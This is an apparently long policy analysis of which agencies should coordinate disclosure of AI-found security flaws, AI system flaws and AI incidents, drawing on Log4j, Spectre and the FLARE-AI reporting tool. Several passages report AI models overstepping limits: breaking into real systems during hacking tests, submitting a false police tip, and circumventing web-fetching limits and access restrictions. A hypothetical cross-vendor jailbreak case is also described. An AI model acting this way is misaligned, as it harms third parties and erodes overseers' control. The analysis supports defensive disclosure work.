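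Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA already recommended P-384 and RSA before this advisory, so Hurst would have expected it to allow them even if nobody had found an attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, similarly pointed out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out does not imply that it is unsafe.

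The guesses led to different advice. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. A maintainer who couldn't yet install post-quantum signatures might switch to RSA on Valsorda's advice, but Prince's statement gave no reason to think RSA was safer. Rob Joyce, the former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the announcements.

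Hurst's strongest point is that maintainers did not need to settle this argument to know what to do, because the replacement standards already existed and everyone agreed that people should adopt them faster. The image library was very different, because nobody could install a fix until the volunteers had written one. Even with the standards available, a maintainer with limited time still has to decide whether to replace web connections or software signatures first, and whether a temporary switch is worth the trouble.

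Organisations that knew more also acted differently from one another. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain's NCSC, which had learned of the discovery from the Americans, kept its target of 2030 for the most important systems. The two dates may be consistent, because an AI company can change its systems more quickly than a national power grid can, but an outsider can't tell from them how urgent the problem is.

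### A fortnight with independent cryptographers

Anthropic handled a different discovery in the same weeks much more openly. On November 16 it gave several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) its results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. It also told the US government. CIRG lists 21 cryptographers, including some at institutions in France, Germany, Switzerland and Singapore.

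Two weeks later, Anthropic published the results and CIRG published its assessment. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) named the affected standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and explained that the new attack would need far more computation against them than known attacks. CIRG advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography and asked AI developers to share what they had tried and which systems had resisted.

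This shows that independent experts, some of them abroad, can check an AI-found weakness in two weeks and explain it without clearances. They may not have been able to handle the December discoveries the same way. The lattice attack was useless in practice, so publishing it helped no attacker, but a usable attack on the curves that protect web traffic would have been much more dangerous to share. Still, Anthropic and the government could have let a few of these cryptographers check a public statement that named the affected methods and described the severity.

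### Criticism and defence

Soghoian, who had earlier questioned Carnegie Mellon over the Tor research, wrote that, as far as he understood, those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy. He feared that panic would push companies into rushed upgrades that took down important systems. He also criticised NIST, which sets the civilian standards. Its only statement, issued late on December 3, named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private disclosures, although VandeHei says a centre inside NIST had known about them for months.

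Soghoian's harder question was whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses and used them for spying. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that, and there is no public evidence that it had. But people will always ask this when the NSA issues a warning. Soghoian also thinks the equities process probably doesn't cover weaknesses in mathematics.

The companies' main defence was that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They noted that other countries also have AI laboratories, which is a reason to warn people quickly but also to hide the method. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the Reuters story that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". VandeHei called the handling "smart, proactive thinking". Neither is a disinterested judge, because Altman's company depends on the government's goodwill and VandeHei's account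 seems to rest largely on people involved.

It was reasonable to withhold the method, but withholding the names of the affected algorithms is harder to defend, because the NSA's own list had already pointed attackers towards the likely ones. Maintainers had the same clue but could not be sure of it. Naming the algorithms might have confirmed the target for attackers, but it would also have stopped the people who most needed to respond from arguing about which ones were affected.

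Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules that would require clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and let the agency see significant findings first. It wasn't clear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Such rules could bring specialists and secure facilities to the work, but they would also exclude many foreign researchers and could prevent another fortnight like the one in November.

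### What the other hosts might have done

CISA could have sent hospitals and utilities practical, unclassified instructions, but it would probably have needed the NSA to check the mathematics. NIST could have attached the warning to its own standards, with new dates for dropping the old methods. NIST promised such a timetable on December 3 and might have had one ready with months of notice.

The Treasury could have briefed banks, which use this cryptography for payments. But Gold Eagle deals with software flaws and patches, and no public account of this case seems to mention it. An industry-run centre would have warned its members quickly, just as the government or the companies warned Cloudflare, while volunteers who maintain cryptographic libraries waited for the public notice.

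CERT/CC would have had a different problem, because its 45-day limit for a report sent on September 30 would have expired on November 14, long before most companies could have changed their systems. Its policy allows more time when a repair involves changing a technical standard, so it could have published later. But it would have set a new date, which the December arrangement did not have.

### Allies and foreign makers

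Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said Britain learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and about algorithms in use, but declined to name the algorithms and said that questions about the secrecy were "for NSA", probably because intelligence agencies generally need a partner's permission to pass on its secrets. Britain's access let it reassure the public, but it couldn't tell British maintainers much more than they could read on the NSA's website.

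Other allies may have known less. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, issued its own notice, which began with recent publications about advances in mathematics. The European Commission said it shared the American concerns, and German authorities said they might have to shorten their deadlines, according to *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026). These statements don't show whether French, Commission or German officials also received a secret briefing.

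Critics often object that Gold Eagle has no built-in route for sharing with allies, and section 2(d) of the order mentions no foreign government or response team. However, CERT/CC already contacts foreign makers through VINCE, and CISA wrote its July guidance on disclosure with Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. This existing cooperation may be enough for an ordinary flaw in a German scan viewer.

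It works less well when a flaw affects many countries at once, because an ally can't count on receiving a favour. A written arrangement could name a contact in each national response team, set a deadline for passing on a report and limit the report's use to defence. The United States would have to accept some risk of leaks and misuse, but could reduce it by naming the affected products and sending the fix before sharing details of the attack. Britain would still hear more through the NSA, but the German maker could get a warning it was allowed to act on.

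## Which host gets fixes out fastest

Even if the German maker acts on a warning, the warning protects nobody until someone writes a fix and hospitals install it. These steps usually take the longest, and a coordinator does neither. A better host could save days or weeks on a typical flaw, but paying people to write fixes and pressing users to install them would probably save more time.

### Where the time goes

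The delay between a report and users being protected has five stages: intake, validation, notifying the makers, writing the fix and installing it. Intake lasts until somebody who can act on the report has read it.

A host has the most control over intake, validation and notification, because it can staff an inbox, hire analysts and keep good contact lists. Even there its control is limited, because it can't act until someone contacts it. In the image-library case, a message took 17 days to reach the volunteers, but the AI developer waited 15 of those days before calling the coordinator. Writing the fix depends on people who know the code, though a host can lend them an engineer. Installing it depends on users, and a host can only ask them to do so unless it has some power over them.

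Suppose a flaw in the hospital scan viewer takes 170 days to go through all five stages. The figures are invented.

| Stage | Days | If validation takes half as long | If installation takes a quarter less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Validation | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Notifying makers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Writing the fix | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Installing the fix | 120 | 120 | 90 |
| Total | 170 | 164 | 140 |

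Halving validation time cuts the total time by less than 4 per cent. The real benefit is probably even smaller, because attackers can study a fix once it is public, so a day's delay in installing it is more dangerous than a day's delay in validating it.

Faster checking can save far more than six days if reports have to queue. A host that receives 100 reports a week but can check only 50 will have 1,000 waiting after 20 weeks, and the next report will wait another 20 weeks. Doubling the checking rate at that point would cut that wait to ten weeks, but the host would also send twice as many reports to the people who write fixes.

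### Half a year of silence

In June 2017 Google's Project Zero told Intel about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in how processors save time by guessing which instructions come next. A malicious program could use them to read another program's passwords and other data. Intel (2018) told Congress that a small group of companies developed the first fixes, and that computer makers and cloud providers then received enough information to test them. The companies planned to publish on January 9, 2018, but the news leaked on January 3. Both CERT/CC and US-CERT, the government's response team, learned of the flaws that day from public reports.

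Some customers had known about the Spectre and Meltdown flaws for months. According to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018), the chip designer Arm told some customers within ten days of learning about them, and Intel reportedly told Chinese companies before it told the US government. Senator John Thune called the late and missing notifications "a big mistake", CyberScoop reported.

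Intel replied that telling hospitals or power companies earlier would not have produced fixes any sooner and would have made a leak more likely. It was probably right about the fixes, since CERT/CC could not have rewritten the code inside Intel's processors, but it did not account for the work of installing them. Thune and Representative Greg Walden wrote that late notice to companies that must test patches extensively can significantly increase the risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018).

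Some of the patches did need testing. Manion (2018) told senators in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* that one Windows update stopped certain computers from starting and another let any user take full control of the machine. Manion, who led CERT/CC's technical work on flaws, thought the companies had done reasonably well but worried too much about leaks. The surprise also drew defenders away from problems that may have been more urgent.

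CERT/CC would have told more makers and at least the US government before publication. That carries some risk, and Manion knew of a few leaks in 30 years by organisations CERT/CC had notified. But the small group didn't keep the secret either, and information about the flaws began to appear publicly in November 2017. Microsoft's programme for warning governments would not have helped, because it gave them five days' notice and the leak came six days before the planned publication date. A coordinator probably couldn't have shortened the half-year embargo by much, but it could have warned the people installing the patches earlier.

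### Sixteen days to a fix

By contrast, the Apache Software Foundation decided that an embargo on the Log4j flaw was impractical because so many products used the tool. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud, which China later penalised, reported the flaw to Apache on November 24, 2021. Apache's developers were discussing the fix on a public website by November 30, and they posted a test version on December 6. On December 9 a Chinese security company published a partly hidden screenshot of an attack, and Apache released the finished fix the next day.

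The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the official account, gives CISA much of the credit for the public response. The board, a panel of government and industry experts, gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. CISA issued a warning on December 10, opened its list of affected products on December 13, and on December 17 ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks. Companies in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative gave CISA 17 analyses of the threat days before publishing them. Defenders valued having one source they could trust, because they were overwhelmed by advice from social media, software makers and the press.

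The Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court, also warned that it would pursue those that failed to protect customers' data from the flaw. The board heard anecdotal reports that the warning prompted many companies to act. The commission added legal pressure to CISA's expertise while remaining a separate agency.

Installation was still slow. Nobody had a full list of the products that contained Log4j, and one cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. Some organisations kept software bills of materials (lists of the components in a program), but none that the board spoke to had used them to find Log4j. Researchers also kept finding new flaws in the tool, so Apache released three more upgrades by December 28. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. By July 2022 the board knew of no significant attack on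 critical infrastructure through Log4j, but few victims were required to report one.

The two cases are hard to compare directly, because replacing a software library is much easier than changing how a processor works. In both, though, engineers wrote the fixes without much help from a coordinator. CISA made the most difference afterwards, when users had to find the flaw in their own systems.

Nobody appears to have published figures on how quickly different hosts get fixes out. Judging by their past work, CERT/CC is probably the fastest at finding the makers of affected products, and CISA at reaching users across many industries. Bank supervisors may be better at getting banks to install a patch. The NSA's knowledge of attacks could get a flaw prioritized, but secrecy rules could cause delays that cancel out the time saved.

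### How soon attackers arrive

One technology company saw a spike in scans for the Log4j flaw less than two hours after it became public. Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it, though defenders struggled to tell attackers from researchers. The board also cites a case from May 2022 in which attackers worked out how to exploit flaws in VMware's products within 48 hours of the updates.

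Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, calculated that the average time attackers took to exploit a newly patched flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. These averages cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploited.

AI models have since made the work easier. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives results from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. A specialised model that OpenAI released to vetted defenders in June 2026 succeeded in 39.5 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for the general model it was based on. The test measures ability, not how soon real attacks begin, but it supports the view of Project Zero's Silvanovich that a patch now reveals the flaw almost at once. If that is right, hospitals that take 120 days to update the scan viewer are exposed for nearly all of that time, however quickly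 a coordinator checked the report.

### Found, confirmed and fixed

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects by May 22, 2026, and knew of 97 patches. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. The share of flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one nearly tripled, to 4,458. At the pace of those five months, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the rest, even if no new reports arrived.

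The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are false alarms and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports, so most of the unpatched flaws have been acknowledged but not yet fixed. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" in its own process, and more than 31,000 candidate flaws had not gone through outside review. Reviewing them faster would mostly add to the maintainers' backlog.

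Outsiders have questioned these figures. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had released too little detail, and saw "something fishy about the data". Later in the year, Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic reported 421 patched flaws on its dashboard but 202 in its public ledger. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check the comparison.

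The outside firms' confirmation rate of 94 per cent should also be read with caution, because it includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). When Claude Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, only one proved to be a vulnerability, while three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Five is a tiny sample, but it shows the reports as a maintainer receives them.

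OpenAI and Google have published less. Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with the security firm Trail of Bits, counts potential bugs, including reports that reviewers later closed. It labels 1,357 of its 2,036 reports "reported + confirmed", but that label covers every report without a proposed or merged fix, so it doesn't show how many bugs reviewers confirmed. Google DeepMind (2025) counts the fixes that its CodeMender tool contributed to open-source projects. Google's Big Sleep tool had earlier found twenty flaws in open-source software, according to Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*.

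| Programme | Date | Reported | Share confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans | November 2026 | 5,087 | 94% of the 6,376 reviewed | 629 (12%) |
| Patch the Planet | After June 2026 | 2,036 | Unclear (1,357 labelled "reported + confirmed") | 466 (23%) |
| OpenAI's Codex Security | June 2026 | Not published | Not published | More than 70,000 marked as fixed by people |
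| Google's CodeMender | October 2025 | Not published | Not published | 72 |

These programmes count different things, so the table can't show which company's models are best. Codex Security's total is high partly because developers use it on their own code. OpenAI also reports another 500,000 Codex Security findings that were automatically classified as fixed, without human confirmation.

Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies owning the code they fixed, while most open-source fixes have to wait for a volunteer.

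### Ten reports for two volunteers

Serious bugs found by Mythos take two weeks to patch on average. If the image library's two volunteers received ten such reports on the same day and fixed them one at a time, they would finish the last fix after 20 weeks. Under the 30-day deadline that Anthropic will apply from January, they would have fixed two bugs before the details of the other eight were due to be published. They could ask for extensions, but would then have more messages to answer.

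OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94 per cent of the widely used open-source projects it studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than nine-tenths of the code added in a year. Maintainers told OpenAI that their problem was too many poor reports, not a shortage of reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. A coordinator that focuses on passing reports along quickly could make their work harder.

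### What would help, and whether it needs a particular host

Central ranking would help the volunteers choose which two flaws to fix first. In August CISA's Nick Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization", according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. But the ranking has to be accurate, and AI models are not yet good judges of severity. Garrity found that, among published findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. The choice of host matters somewhat for ranking, because CISA and the NSA are more likely than a university to know which flaws attackers are using.

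Automatically removing duplicates would save maintainers from reading about the same bug twice. Anthropic lowered its totals in November after finding that many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings, even though it employs six outside firms to check them. Projects had also patched 18 of Anthropic's published findings before it reported them. Any host could run deduplication software, and Gold Eagle already does, but a host can match only the reports it receives. A host that companies trust would catch more duplicates, but the benefit would be modest unless most of the large finders took part.

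Money for maintainers probably helps most and depends least on the host. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how security engineers review findings before maintainers see them and then help write the patches. Projects have accepted fixes for 23 per cent of its reported bugs, about twice Anthropic's share. This is encouraging, but the comparison is not fair because these projects had agreed to take part and many of the bugs are minor. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes funding for maintainers through two open-source security groups, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. Neither group appears to have published how many AI-found flaws its money has helped to fix.

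The engineers that the White House promised for Gold Eagle could do the same work from the Treasury, CISA or a university. The NSA might be an exception. After the reports that it had planted a weakness in an encryption standard, volunteers would want to review its engineers' patches carefully, which would also take time.

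## One host or several

One host could handle software flaws found by AI, flaws in AI systems and AI incidents, or each could have its own host. A single place to report helps people who don't know which organisation to contact, but handling the three kinds of report requires different skills and legal powers. The best arrangement is probably one reporting form shared by several organisations, as long as one of them takes charge of each case.

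### The case for one host

A person who notices a fault often can't tell what kind it is. If a hospital's chatbot shows one patient another patient's records, the cause may be a bug in ordinary code, a prompt that got past the safeguards or a careless setting. At present, the bug could be a matter for VINCE, the prompt for the model's developer and the setting for the hospital's supplier. The number of possible places to report faults is also growing. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, California announced its own AI Cyber Defense Program in August 2026, which covers both finding flaws and responding to incidents.

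One host would also be better placed to see patterns. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so a host that received reports from all of that partner's customers might have traced the mistake early. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

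The British government's AI Security Institute published a separate report in August. In nine of its 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so this was a different mistake with a similar result. Comparing the cases meant collecting them from several companies' websites and a government blog, or from public registries. One registry entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers three of the four Claude break-ins in an AI-written summary.

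No host could have warned anyone about the earliest of the four break-ins, though. It happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some of the relevant ones. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If somebody had spotted the break-in in January, a warning might have prevented the other three, which happened between April and July.

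### The case for several

Each of the three kinds of report needs different people to investigate and act on it. Maintainers fix a software flaw, an AI developer changes its model, and a hospital restores its own bookings. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that technical teams are best at examining a model's weaknesses, while specialists in the field where people use it can better judge its effects. They were writing about testing, but the same applies after something has gone wrong, since a person who can diagnose a crash in an image library may know nothing about how a hospital schedules surgery.

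Some powers also conflict when one host holds them. A company will tell an investigator less if the investigator's office can also fine it, as the banks' experience with the OCC suggests. If the host also spies, foreign makers have a reason to avoid it.

A single host would also keep unfixed software flaws, prompts that defeat safeguards and confidential accounts of incidents in one place, so a thief who broke in would get them all. Splitting these records among several hosts limits the damage from one theft, but it gives thieves more places to try. It also makes duplicate reports harder to catch, unless the hosts compare short descriptions of their cases without exchanging the full details.

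### How FLARE-AI sends one report to many recipients

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt to let people report AI flaws through one entry point without requiring a single host. To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and, between June and August 2025, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, CERT/CC, CISA, incident databases and universities.

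Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms have between seven and 53 fields. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide what to handle first. Many AI researchers did not know that the reporting channels existed. The survey found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

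FLARE-AI works in four steps:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether somebody with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question ends the normal process and brings up advice on which authorities to contact, because even sending the evidence may be illegal.
2. The reporter fills in six required fields and can add more, up to about 30. The form shows only the questions that suit the case.
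3. The software writes the report in a standard format that other computers can read, and uses the name of the affected model to suggest recipients.
4. The reporter downloads the report, or chooses among dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases. The software then sends it through their own systems or official email addresses.

FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report by default, so it doesn't create a central store that could be stolen. But a report sent to ten organisations can leak from any of them. The form solves the problem of whom to tell, but it doesn't set a publication date or put anyone in charge, so somebody still has to run the embargo.

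Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed sooner. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had found before, which exposed confusing wording and missing options. Longpre and colleagues leave its effects on the number of reports, the speed of triage and the quality of coordination to future research. They mostly consulted people in North America and Europe, and they acknowledge that the machine-readable reports may be harder for small developers to use than for large ones. People could also abuse the system to send junk to dozens of inboxes at once. Several organisations have promised to connect to it, but they may not have the staff to read what arrives. It doesn't prepare submissions for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, so it doesn't replace legally required reports.

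### One prompt, five chatbots

Suppose a researcher in Kenya finds a prompt that gets five companies' chatbots to explain how to make a poison gas. Three of the companies are American members of the Frontier Model Forum, one is Chinese, and one is a French company whose model anyone can download.

The Forum would be the fastest host for its three members, whose engineers could try the text that afternoon, but the other two companies would not be told. NIST's testing centre could check the American models quickly and judge how useful the answers would be to an attacker, but it has no known agreement with the Chinese or French developer. The NSA might know whether a foreign group was already using the trick. However, the researcher might not want to write to a spy agency, and the NSA could hardly send classified analysis to a Chinese company.

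The Treasury would probably refer the report elsewhere, because Gold Eagle deals with software flaws. CISA could accept it under its AI playbook, but the 2015 information-sharing law probably wouldn't protect a developer that discussed the prompt with the agency. CERT/CC could write to all five companies and, under its 45-day limit, would publish on April 15.

CERT/CC is therefore the best choice to lead, with the Forum and NIST's centre doing the tests. CERT/CC's record is mixed, since six large companies gave it no statement for its 2025 notice on a very similar case. FLARE-AI could deliver the report to all five companies and to CERT/CC on March 1. But without a coordinator, the first company to fix its chatbot might announce the fix and prompt people to try the other four. The French company can't recall the copies of its model, so CERT/CC would also have to warn the people running them,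 preferably without printing the text.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. The model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

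Two days later the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts such behaviour into four groups. Different people needed to know about each:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. The server's operator needed to know, and so did the software's maker if anyone else used the same code.
- Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. The organisation that received the form, such as the police, needed to discard it.
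- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee. That concerned the owner of the data.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Only Anthropic could correct that.

This one disclosure therefore included all three kinds of report: a flaw in ordinary software, flaws in an AI system, and incidents. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

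Anthropic should have told the police the day somebody there recognised the tip as false. The police could have discarded it without knowing why the model had sent it. If Anthropic only noticed in late September, better monitoring would have saved more time than a stricter reporting rule. Other AI developers needed a warning once Anthropic understood the cause, because their agents fill in forms too. Telling the White House was less urgent, because it could look for patterns across agencies but could not remove a tip from a city's website.

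Anthropic did not need a host to reach the police, since it knew whose website it was and could have called. An intermediary could have helped with the wider warning. CISA has contacts across government, and the Multi-State ISAC could have alerted the cities that pay for membership. CERT/CC would have been the right place to report the server flaw if it affected other users, and NIST's centre could have tested whether other companies' models behaved the same way. The Treasury and the NSA had little to add.

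### Who must report, and how soon

None of the main AI incident rules seems to have required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define such incidents similarly, mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a false tip doesn't qualify. Both laws also set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, and Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, may fall below it.

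The EU's AI Act has a broader trigger for reporting. A "serious incident" includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report such incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days. The Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, Article 73, will have little practical effect until December 2027 at the earliest, because the EU has postponed the rules for those systems.

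The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, asks them to make sure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in Mascellino's paraphrase. This commitment fits Anthropic's cases better than California's law does. But the reports go to an independent committee of the company's own board, and President Trump described the accord only as morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up this part of the accord as "police yourselves". The accord also calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the company's controls, but that reviewer reports to the same committee.

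| Rule | Who receives the report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California's SB 53, urgent cases | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
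| EU code of practice | The same | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious harm | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | National market surveillance authority | Serious incident | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure |
| White House Accord | Committee of the company's board | None specified | None specified |

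The legal deadlines generally start when the company learns of the incident or of its model's part in it. A developer that overlooks a break-in for seven months, as Anthropic did with the January case, can still report on time. Reports go to an authority, which may or may not warn the victim. Whether an incident must be reported also depends on each law's definitions. In the case of the hospital whose scheduling agent cancelled three hundred operations, the developer of the underlying model might have to report to the EU's AI Office if patients suffered serious harm, while California would probably receive no report.

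### Proposals for dividing the work

In May 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which Congress did not pass. It would have split the work among existing agencies. NIST would have adapted its vulnerability database to AI, and CISA would have adapted the CVE programme. A new public database would have recorded voluntary reports of AI incidents, and the NSA would have run a research centre on attacks against AI. The plan gave each agency familiar work, but it depended heavily on NIST's database, which had almost stopped processing vulnerabilities three months before the bill was introduced.

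Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed a "federated" system the same year. Several agencies would collect incidents in a common format, using compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. This suits the hospital case, because a health agency would understand what a cancelled operation means, but it works less well for the five-chatbot case, where no single industry's agency would be responsible.

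Neither plan covers disputes in which a company denies a flaw, as DeepSeek did. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, also in 2024, suggested an independent panel to rule on such disputes. CERT/CC could cite the panel's ruling in its notices, though the company could ignore it.

American aviation divides the work among three bodies. NASA collects confidential reports, the FAA enforces the rules, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. The board can't fine anyone, and the law bars its accident reports from use in lawsuits for damages. This separation lets investigators be blunt without deciding anyone's punishment, though AI is likely to produce many more kinds of accident than the board has seen.

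The table below gives a rough judgement of how well each host could perform each function.

| Host | Intake | Triage | Warning | Investigation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Weak, because it deters foreign finders | Strong on known attacks | Secrecy slows it | Strong on foreign hackers | No power over makers |
| CISA | Good | Good with enough staff | Best across industries | Good on intrusions | Mostly limited to federal agencies |
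| Treasury and bank supervisors | Mainly banks | Little technical role | Good for banks | Good inside banks | Strong over banks |
| NIST and its testing centre | Good for developers with agreements | Useful definitions and tests | Limited | Good on models, with consent | None |
| CERT/CC | Best for flaws | Good but short of analysts | Best for makers | Good on flaws | None |
| Industry centres | Members only | Useful to members | Fast for members | Shared lessons | None |

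CERT/CC is the strongest candidate for receiving reports of flaws and passing them to the makers of the affected systems, with CISA warning everyone else. The NSA can help rank reports without being in charge of them, and NIST can supply the definitions. Enforcement is best left to regulators and state attorneys general, and kept separate from the organisation that receives voluntary reports.

None of the bodies on the list is an obvious choice to investigate AI incidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which wrote the official report on the Log4j vulnerability, came closest, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. If the hospital's agent cancelled those operations now, no American body would clearly be responsible for finding out why.
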